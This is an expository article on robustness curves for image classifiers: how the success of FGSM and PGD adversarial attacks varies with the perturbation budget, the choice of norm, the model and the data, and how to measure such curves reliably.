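# How the success of PGD attacks on classifiers changes with the perturbation budget, the model and the training set

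## What does a robustness curve show?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they can be very accurate on new images of the same kind. That accuracy can collapse when somebody alters the images on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Often a person cannot see the change. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that random noise does far less harm, even when it is much larger than the attacker's change.

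A robustness curve plots how often an attack succeeds against how much the attacker may change the input. The horizontal axis gives the size of the permitted change, and the vertical axis gives the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies under some change of that size or smaller. Many papers report only one point of this curve. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one size of change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of current benchmarks in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

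### Budgets and norms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these values to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image, and the perturbation budget ε is the maximum size allowed for the perturbation.

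The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. If an attacker shifts each of the 784 values of an MNIST digit by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, is 0.1. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 78.4, and the ℓ0 norm, the number of values changed, is 784. A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm. The measurements in this section all use ℓ∞, so the budget limits the change to each value separately.

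Budgets for colour images are usually written as fractions of 255, such as 8/255, because ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. The smallest step the file can record is therefore 1/255 of the range. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every other colour value in the image can change independently. Risse and colleagues list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, and 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, but could find no stated reasons for these choices. The MNIST budgets are much larger (0.3 is more than 76 steps), but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. Some papers leave the pixel values unscaled and write 8 instead of 8/255.

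### One step or many

PGD attacks use the gradient of the loss, which is also used to train the network. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose true class is known. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class, which is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, meaning how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker with full access to the model keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

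The simplest way to do this takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in x, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

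In a deep network, the slope of the loss changes as the input moves away from x, so a direction that raises the loss at x may not raise it a little further out. Kurakin and colleagues ran the one-step attack against Inception v3, an image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The smallest budgets halved the model's accuracy, which then stayed roughly the same until the budget reached 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

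Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and computes a fresh gradient before each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It begins at a random point within the budget around x and then repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the length of a step and Π, the projection, returns any point that has strayed outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞ the projection amounts to clipping. Each value must stay within ε of the original, and it must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result would not be an image.

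With a budget of 0.10, a pixel whose original value is 0.50 must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. If the random start puts it at 0.53 and the gradient is positive, the first step of 0.04 moves it to 0.57 and the second to 0.61, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. The other 783 pixels have also changed by then, so the gradient for this pixel may have changed sign, and the third step may bring it back down to 0.56. A pixel whose original value is 0.97 has less room, from 0.87 to 1, because values cannot exceed 1. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the image after the last step.

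FGSM is PGD with a single step of length ε and no random start. The random start lets the attacker run PGD several times on one image and keep the best result. The measured robustness depends on the number of restarts as well as on the number and length of the steps.

PGD also serves as a training tool. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of a robust model as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

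The set S contains every perturbation δ within a chosen budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Adversarial training approximates the solution by alternating between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that on CIFAR-10, a wide network with ordinary training had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under PGD at 8/255. With adversarial training at that same budget, it had 87.3% and 45.8%. The objective contains only one budget, but the choice of that budget affects the rest of the curve too.

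### Counting the errors

Several different percentages go by similar names. The robust error R(ε) is the share of all test inputs that the model misclassifies under some change within the budget. Inputs that it gets wrong with no change at all count as well, so R(0) is the ordinary test error. Robust accuracy is 1 − R(ε). The attack success rate, in the sense that Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give it, leaves out the inputs that were wrong from the start and asks what share of the initially correct ones the attack turns into errors:

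success rate = (R(ε) − R(0)) / (1 − R(0))

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) converts attack success rate to robust accuracy by multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the success rate.

The choice between robust accuracy and attack success rate can reverse a comparison. Mądry and colleagues also adversarially trained a version of their CIFAR-10 network with a tenth of the width. It reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under PGD, against 87.3% and 45.8% for the wide network. The wide network is therefore better by 2.1 points of robust accuracy. But PGD overturned (79.4 − 43.7) / 79.4 = 45.0% of the narrow network's correct answers and (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3 = 47.5% of the wide network's, so the narrow network is better by success rate. Both calculations are correct, and they disagree because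 the success rate is measured relative to clean accuracy, which is higher for the wide network.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, instead define "attack success rate" as a fraction of all inputs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) does the same, treating the rate as robust accuracy from the attacker's side. Under this definition, the wide network's rate is 54.2% if the initial errors count as successes. Rates of 54% in one paper and 47% in another may therefore describe the same network under the same attack, and a reader needs the clean accuracy to convert between them.

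Papers also define "error" in different ways. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that papers often count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original input correctly, while some accept any change of prediction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions, in which the model's answer on the altered image differs from its answer on the original, from the true class of the altered image, or from the true class of the original. R(ε) uses the last definition. The three nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the changes are too small to alter what the image shows.

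Attack papers also differ in the constraints that a successful example has to meet. *Back in Black* (2021) discusses two attacks on Inception v3 with reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%, but these rates alone don't show which attack is stronger.

### The curve itself

The formal definition comes from Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. For a classifier f, a norm and a distribution P of inputs x with labels y, the robustness curve is the function

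R(ε) = P( there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y )

On a finite test set, the probability becomes a fraction of the inputs. Many authors instead plot robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε), which starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. Göpfert and colleagues also define a "margin curve", which measures how many predictions change and so starts at zero whatever the classifier's accuracy.

The true curve can never fall as ε grows. If a change of size 0.05 fools the model on some image, an attacker with a budget of 0.10 can use the same change, so every input that counts as an error at the smaller budget also counts at the larger one. Similarly, any perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is at most ε also has an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε, so at equal ε the ℓ∞ curve lies at or above the ℓ2 curve.

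Each correctly classified input has a margin, which is the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. The input counts as an error once ε reaches that margin. The height of the curve at ε is the error rate at ε = 0 plus the share of inputs whose margins are no larger than ε. Where the curve is steep, many inputs have margins close to that value of ε.

Computing these margins exactly is usually infeasible for large networks. PGD can miss errors that exist, but every error it finds is real, so a curve measured with PGD gives a lower bound on R(ε) and an upper bound on robust accuracy.

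### A measured example

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, without any defence, for two passes through the training images. It classified 98.63% of the 10,000 test digits correctly. They then attacked it with FGSM and with 20-step PGD at six budgets. The formula above converts their accuracies into the success rates below.

| ε (ℓ∞) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Robust error found by PGD | PGD success rate |
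|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 1.37% | – |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 2.42% | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 6.10% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 24.86% | 23.8% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 67.53% | 67.1% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 93.98% | 93.9% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 99.59% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.15, for example, the network started with 9,863 correct answers and kept 3,247, so PGD overturned 6,616 of them, or 67.1%. This calculation assumes that PGD did not correct any of the 137 digits the network had already misclassified, which is a fair assumption because the attack increases the loss. Robust error and success rate are almost equal here because the clean accuracy is so high. They can differ by several percentage points on CIFAR-10, as the two networks of Mądry and colleagues show.

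The choice of attack matters much more than the choice of rate. At ε = 0.15, FGSM overturned 39.0% of the correct answers, about 28 points fewer than PGD on the same network. The random start hardly affected the result, as accuracy under PGD stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% over five starts at that budget. The true success curve may still be higher than the PGD column, since 20 steps of 0.01 cannot move a pixel across the whole permitted interval once ε exceeds 0.10.

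The margins in the table are very unevenly distributed. Of the digits the network classified correctly, PGD needed a perturbation of no more than 0.05 to fool it on about 5%, between 0.10 and 0.20 on about 70%, and more than 0.20 on about 6%.

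## Why does the success rate rise with the budget, and what shape does the rise take?

The success rate rises with the budget because a larger budget exceeds the margins of more inputs. The shape of the rise therefore depends on how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's answer changes. If F(ε) is the share of correctly classified inputs whose margin is at most ε, the robustness curve is

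R(ε) = R(0) + (1 − R(0)) · F(ε)

F is the cumulative distribution function of the margins, so F(ε) is the success rate of a perfect attack with budget ε. The slope of F at ε is the density of margins at ε, which is the share of inputs, per unit of distance, that lie about ε from the boundary.

For the MNIST network that Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer attacked, the error under PGD rose by 8.5 percentage points for each 0.01 added to ε between 0.10 and 0.15. The density of images by the smallest ε at which PGD succeeds has a peak, probably in that range. A density with one peak away from zero gives an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens once few correct answers remain.

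The area under a plot of robust accuracy against the budget equals the average margin over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Scionis and colleagues use this area to compare attacks on the same model, since a stronger attack finds smaller perturbations and so gives a smaller area.

### Linear classifiers

Exact margins are impractical to compute for most networks, but a short formula gives them for a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, w·x + b, and picks one of two classes by the score's sign. To change the class, the attacker has to move the score by |w·x + b|, so the margin depends on how far a given budget can move the score.

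Under ℓ∞, the attacker shifts every value by ε in whichever direction helps, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation points along w and moves the score by ε‖w‖₂. Under ℓ1, the attacker spends the whole budget on the value with the largest weight. Risse and colleagues cover all these cases with Hölder's inequality, which limits w·δ to ‖w‖q‖δ‖p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖·‖q is the dual of ‖·‖p, and the margin is

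margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

Take a classifier with the two weights 3 and 4 and an input whose score is 8.4. Its ℓ∞ margin is 8.4 / (3 + 4) = 1.2, its ℓ2 margin is 8.4 / 5 = 1.68, and its ℓ1 margin is 8.4 / 4 = 2.1. Another input would have other margins, but in the same proportions, because the divisors depend only on the weights. The ℓ∞ curve of this classifier therefore has the same height at ε = 1 as its ℓ2 curve at ε = 1.4. Changing the norm stretches or compresses the horizontal axis and leaves the shape alone. (The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.)

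When a classifier's decision boundary is curved, as a neural network's is, the curve of success rate against budget in one norm doesn't determine the shape of the curve in another. Göpfert and colleagues give an example in the plane, where the boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The ℓ2 success rate therefore jumps from 0 to 100% at ε = 1. The same points lie at various ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the parabola, so the success rates in those norms rise in steps.

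The linear formula also helps explain why random noise does so little damage. Random changes to some input values raise the score and changes to others lower it, so most of the effect cancels. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier tolerates random noise with a Euclidean length of roughly √d times its average margin, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

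### An example with two Gaussian classes

Suppose that each input has 100 features and belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. In class +1 every feature has mean μ, in class −1 every feature has mean −μ, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ blurs them all. The classifier gives every feature a weight of 1 and has no constant term. For a general weight vector w, with **μ** the vector of feature means, the robust error under ℓ∞ is

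R(ε) = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − w·**μ**) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, multiply the score by the true class, so that positive values mean correct answers. The result is normal with mean w·**μ** and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the attacker can lower it by ε‖w‖₁.

With μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the three quantities are w·**μ** = 20, ‖w‖₂ = 10 and ‖w‖₁ = 100, so the formula reduces to Φ(10ε − 2). The table shows this curve and two others for the same classifier on different data.

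| Data | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.2, σ = 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| μ = 0.1, σ = 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| μ = 0.2, σ = 2 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 84.1% |

On the original data, shifting each feature by 0.2 raises the error from 2.3% to 50%, although the shift is only a fifth of the noise already in each feature. A single feature would identify the class only 58% of the time. The classifier reaches 97.7% accuracy by adding up 100 such features, and the attacker can shift all of them in the wrong direction at once. If each feature instead moved by 0.2 up or down at random, the error would rise only to about 2.5%.

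Halving μ moves the curve 0.1 to the left. The classifier is unchanged, and retraining would not help, since equal weights are still the most accurate choice. A higher clean error accounts for part of the change, but the attack success rate at ε = 0.1 also rises, from 13.9% to 40.6%. Doubling the noise instead gives the same clean error as halving μ, but a curve that is half as steep. At ε = 0.2, the classifier's robust error differs by 34 points between these two data sets, although it is equally accurate on both without an attack.

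Changing only the classifier can also move the curve. Fawzi and colleagues describe a toy task with images of a vertical or a horizontal line, in which the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter overall. With 2 × 2 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.05 per pixel, up for vertical lines and down for horizontal ones, a linear classifier that looks only at brightness labels every image correctly, with an ℓ2 margin of 0.1 for each. A quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line also labels every image correctly, but with margins of about 0.71. The curve therefore jumps to 100% at a budget of 0.1 for the linear classifier and about 0.71 for the quadratic one.

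No accurate linear classifier can do better than 0.1 on that task. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for two equally common classes, the average ℓ2 margin of a linear classifier with no constant term is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term proportional to its error rate. They also trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. A linear classifier had an average margin of 0.08 and a test error of 7.0%, while the most robust non-linear one had a margin of 0.32 and an error of 0.5%. The average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class was 0.72, so even the more robust classifier's boundary was much closer to the data than it had to be.

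### A power law at small budgets

In 2017 a group at Google Brain reported that the start of the curve has nearly the same form for very different models. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured the excess error, R(ε) − R(0), at small budgets and found that it grows as a power of ε:

R(ε) − R(0) ≈ A · ε^B

For FGSM and PGD, the exponent B fell between 0.9 and 1.3. Doubling the budget doubles the excess error when B = 1 and multiplies it by about 2.5 when B = 1.3.

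The exponent was similar across a wide range of models. On ImageNet, a series of large networks had exponents between 0.9 and 1.1. On MNIST, Cubuk and colleagues randomly sampled thousands of fully connected and convolutional architectures, and representative ones had exponents between 0.9 and 1.2. A 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 had an exponent of 0.99. Cubuk and colleagues also shuffled the MNIST labels and trained a network until it had memorised them all. Although its classes corresponded to nothing in the images, its exponent on the training images was 1.2, so neither the content of the images nor the ability to generalise can explain the exponent.

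These experiments are limited evidence about PGD curves because nearly all the measurements used FGSM and the budgets were tiny. The PGD exponent of 1.3 comes from a fully connected network on MNIST. On ImageNet, the power law held below 0.2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, a fifth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. At 0.2, the models already had an excess error of 10% to 25%.

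### The gap between the top two classes

Cubuk and colleagues derived the exponent from the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. An attack usually succeeds by closing the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, Δ₁₂. In more than 95% of the successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50 (on the 0–255 scale), the network switched to the class that originally had the second-largest logit.

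For a small enough perturbation, each logit changes in proportion to ε. If Γ₁ and Γ₂ are the rates at which the attack changes the top two logits, the gap closes at

ε̂ = Δ₁₂ / (Γ₂ − Γ₁)

This is the linear margin formula with the gap in place of the score and the rate at which the gap closes in place of the dual norm. The linear prediction is the smallest such value over all rival classes. On MNIST test images, it was closer to the true threshold when that threshold was smaller.

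The rates differ from input to input, which makes the distribution of ε̂ hard to calculate. Cubuk and colleagues therefore replaced them with their averages over the data set, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. The excess error at budget ε is then the share of inputs whose gap is smaller than a fixed multiple of ε, so it depends only on the distribution of gaps near zero.

For that distribution they made a bolder assumption, that the logits are independent random draws from one common distribution. The density of the gap Δ between the largest logit and the j-th largest is then proportional to Δ^(j−2) when Δ is small. For the runner-up, j = 2, so the density near zero is a nonzero constant and some inputs have arbitrarily small gaps. Integrating this constant density from 0 to ε gives an excess error proportional to ε, so B = 1.

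Cubuk and colleagues acknowledge that real logits are not independent. They compared the logit gaps of NASNet-A, their most accurate ImageNet model, with the gaps in five million sets of ten random numbers. The distributions of Δ₁₂ were almost the same near zero. The powers for lower-ranked classes rose with j, as predicted, but most were not whole numbers.

Much weaker assumptions than these are enough to explain the exponent. Any margin distribution whose density at zero is finite and positive produces a curve that starts as a straight line, with slope A equal to that density. If the density rises with distance from the boundary, a power-law fit gives an exponent somewhat above 1. The Gaussian example has no logits and no random draws of scores, yet its excess error grows with an exponent of 1.14 between ε = 0.01 and 0.02. The common exponent is therefore evidence of little more than that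 every model has some inputs arbitrarily close to its boundary.

Training may leave some images close to the decision boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the margins of training images in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, after each pass through the data. Training pushes the boundary towards images that the network misclassifies. Just after the boundary passes such an image, the network classifies it correctly but with a very small margin.

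### Where the power law ends

The exponent was clearly higher for the one-step least-likely-class method, or "step l.l.", which pushes the input towards the class with the lowest logit. Cubuk and colleagues found exponents of 1.8 to 2.2 for it on ImageNet and 1.8 to 2.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their formula explains why the exponent is higher, because gaps to lower-ranked classes are rarely close to zero, but it doesn't explain the size of the difference. If an attack on ten classes could succeed only by lifting the last class to the top, the formula would give an exponent of 9. Pushing towards one class presumably moves the other logits too, and the runner-up sometimes overtakes the top class by accident. Since the margins were the same for every attack, the higher exponent means that a badly aimed attack can give a curve of the wrong shape as well as the wrong height.

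The excess error levels off at larger budgets, and Cubuk and colleagues suggested that a different mechanism takes over. Some levelling off is unavoidable because excess error cannot exceed clean accuracy. A single distribution of margins also produces both a linear rise at small budgets and a plateau, without a second mechanism, if some inputs have margins near zero and few have margins beyond a certain distance. A plateau measured with FGSM, such as the one Kurakin and colleagues found for Inception v3, may also occur because a one-step attack is weak.

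The power law can also fail well before the plateau. On the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues, the excess error under PGD grew from 1.05 points at ε = 0.02 to 4.73 at 0.05 and 23.49 at 0.10. The exponent therefore rose from 1.6 over the first interval to 2.3 over the second, rather than staying constant. The smallest budget is about five steps on the 0–255 scale, and the curve is already rising towards its hump there.

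The models shared only the exponent, B. The constant A and the budget at which the curve saturates varied a great deal, and these differences make some models more robust than others. With B = 1, halving A halves the excess error at every small budget. Cubuk and colleagues included two ImageNet networks that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples. This training helped at budgets between 0.2 and 32 but made little difference below 0.2. At 0.2, NASNet-A with ordinary training had a lower excess error than either network.

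### Adversarially trained models

Training on one-step adversarial examples is a weak defence by present standards, so these two networks are a poor test of whether the account holds for robust models. Later work supports the general account but corrects its description of the logit gap's role.

Cubuk and colleagues tried to reduce A by adding a training penalty for uncertain predictions. The penalty made small gaps between logits rarer and improved accuracy under direct attack, but attacks built on a separate copy of the model worked about as well as before. This is a warning sign that the model may not have become more robust. A larger gap helps only if the attacker cannot close it proportionally faster. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every gap ten times larger but leaves its answers and margins unchanged.

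A network can be more robust than another despite having smaller gaps. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary network had 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a strong attack. The adversarially trained network had 74.0% and 41.5%, but its gaps were much smaller, and their distribution peaked at zero. Its robustness must therefore come from the denominator of the formula, the rate at which an attack closes the gap. Averaging that rate over a data set may be acceptable within one model, but the average differs greatly between models.

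Within a single robust model, the logit gap is usually a good guide to an image's margin. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, estimated the ℓ∞ margins of 10,000 test images for a range of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. In all but two CIFAR-10 models, images with larger logit gaps also tended to have larger margins, with rank correlations of up to 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. They also checked the margins against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests one budget at a time. The share of images that were correctly classified and had margins above 8/255 differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The two methods therefore give nearly the same height for the curve at that budget.

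No one seems to have published a refit of the power law on strongly adversarially trained models, but recent measurements allow a rough one. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that would fool two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 100 CIFAR-10 images that both classified correctly. One version was trained ordinarily and the other adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their reported accuracies correspond to the following numbers of fooled images.

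| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 5 | 12 | 28 | 60 | 97 |

For the adversarially trained network, raising the budget tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, multiplied the number of fooled images by 12, which gives an exponent of about 1.1. That is within the range found in 2017, and it holds up to budgets that fool more than half the images. But the sample is small, and with three or eight fooled images at ε = 0.1 instead of five, the exponent would have been 1.3 or 0.9. The ordinary network is nearly saturated at 0.25, so any straight part of its curve must lie at smaller budgets than these. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, which should make the linear approximation more accurate for such models.

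The two rows differ mostly by a stretch of the horizontal axis, but adversarial training can also change the curve's shape. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained with both adversarial training and a penalty on small margins. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed at about 0.1, the budget used in training. They suggest that the models may have overfitted to that budget, with boundaries just far enough from the data to pass a test at 0.1.

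## How is the curve measured with PGD?

Measuring a curve starts with choosing a norm and a grid of budgets. A change of slope at the training budget, like the one Risse and colleagues found at 0.1, is visible only if the grid includes budgets on both sides of it. The grid should start at zero, because the clean error is needed to convert robust error to a success rate. It should continue until the model gets every input wrong, because a curve that levels off earlier may be a sign that the attack has failed.

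The right spacing between budgets differs greatly between models. Dong and colleagues attacked eight CIFAR-10 models with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. They left out PGD because the two often give similar results. The median of the smallest successful perturbations was 0.002 for an ordinarily trained network, about half a step on the 0–255 scale, and 0.030 for an adversarially trained one, nearly eight steps. A grid of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and so on would trace the adversarially trained network's curve well but show the other as little more than a single jump.

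Scionis and colleagues used a different grid of perturbation budgets for each model when they measured curves with AutoAttack. They took the smallest perturbations that other attacks had found for that model, set nine budgets at percentiles of those sizes, added the usual benchmark budget and interpolated linearly between the results. This puts most of the budgets where the curve is steep. For a model that nobody has attacked before, the percentiles can come from a rough sweep with few steps.

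### Loss and restarts

PGD then runs at every budget on the grid. The result depends on the loss, the number of restarts, the number of steps and the step size, so a published curve should come with all four settings.

Changing only the loss can move a curve by several points. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked the same adversarially trained networks with several losses at a budget of 8/255. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 100 steps and one restart.

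| Loss | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | 68.23% | 39.59% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% |

The DLR loss divides the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. This makes the loss insensitive to the scale of the logits. The targeted version pushes the input towards a particular wrong class, and the attacker repeats it for several classes.

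Cross-entropy does worse here partly because it depends only on the probability of the true class, but the attack succeeds only when another class becomes more probable. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SDM* with two perturbations of one image. The first lowered the probability of the true class to 30.25%, but no other class rose above 20.24%, so the attack failed. The second left the true class at 34.74% but raised another class to 57.45%, so it succeeded. The cross-entropy loss was higher for the failed perturbation (1.196 against 1.057), so an attack that maximises this loss would select it over the successful one.

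With restarts, an input counts as an error if any run succeeds. On the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues, accuracy under PGD barely changed between five random starts. Restarts could still help there, because each start may fool about the same number of digits but not the same ones, in which case the five together would find more errors than any one of them. Scionis and colleagues used a greedy algorithm to divide 4,000 queries per input (forward or backward passes through the model) among several attacks, choosing at each stage the option that improved the measured curves most per query. Under ℓ∞, the algorithm allocated 1,800 of the 4,000 queries to random restarts.

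### Why the step size must grow with the budget

In T steps of length α, PGD can move a pixel value by at most Tα. The permitted interval is 2ε wide, so a pixel that starts at one end may have to move 2ε to reach the best value for the attack. If Tα is much smaller than 2ε, the attack can't use the whole budget. With T fixed, a step size that works at a small budget therefore becomes too short as ε grows.

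Steps can also be too long. If α is 2ε or more, every step overshoots the interval and the projection returns the pixel to one end of it, so the attack can't settle on any value in between.

The best step size did grow with the budget in *RAID* (2025), where Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues attacked detectors of AI-generated images. They tried three step sizes on 1,000 images. With ten steps, the success rates were as follows.

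| Step size | ε = 8/255 (0.031) | ε = 16/255 (0.063) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| 0.03 | 57.6% | 78.7% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 73.2% |

The best step was about a third of the budget at 8/255 and about half of it at 16/255. At 32/255, steps of 0.03 and 0.05 gave success rates of 86.8% and 87.5%. Using a step of 0.01 at every budget would have distorted the shape of the curve as well as its height. The success rate would have appeared to rise by 5 points between 8/255 and 16/255, compared with 13.9 points under the best settings.

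These percentages measure something different from the success rates elsewhere in the PGD literature. Eddoubi and colleagues used a transfer attack, computing each perturbation on six detectors and testing it on a seventh. A step size may do well here because its perturbations carry over to other models, rather than because it raises the loss most. They also defined the success rate as the relative drop in AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random generated image higher than a random real one. A drop from 0.90 to 0.45 counts as 50%, however many images changed predicted class. The experiment is good evidence that one step size doesn't suit every budget, but the best ratio for a direct attack may be different.

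A simple remedy is to make the step a fixed fraction of the budget. Dong and colleagues used 0.15ε in most experiments, with 20 steps for direct attacks. Each pixel can then move up to 3ε, enough to cross the interval at any budget. Adapting the step size during the attack is better still. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, and none of the top-ranked ones used a fixed step size.

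### Why a measured curve can dip

The true curve never falls as the budget grows, but the measured curve can when PGD is run afresh at each budget without reusing earlier successes. The run at a larger budget starts from a different point and takes a different path, so it may miss an adversarial example that the run at a smaller budget found.

When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked one of their detectors with full access to its gradients, the success rate fell from 93.7% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 91.6% at 32/255. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the second figure must be too low.

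An input counts as an error at ε if PGD has fooled the model on it at any budget up to ε. This keeps the measured curve from falling as ε increases. The estimate is valid because, for every error counted, PGD has found a perturbation within ε that fools the model.

Successes have to be tracked for each input. Suppose PGD fools a model on 500 of 1,000 inputs at 8/255 and on 490 at 12/255, but 30 of the original 500 are not among the 490. The correct count at 12/255 is 520, the 490 plus those 30. Carrying forward the higher percentage from 8/255 would remove the dip but give only 500.

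Within a single run, PGD may enter a region where the model is wrong and leave it before the last step. Many implementations return only the final point, so Cinà and colleagues wrapped each model in code that stores the best adversarial example seen at any step.

### Finding the smallest successful budget for each input

A grid shows only that an input's threshold lies between two neighbouring budgets. Dong and colleagues instead searched for each input's threshold with a binary search over ε. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar search, which begins at 1/255 for ℓ∞ and allows ten attack runs per input.

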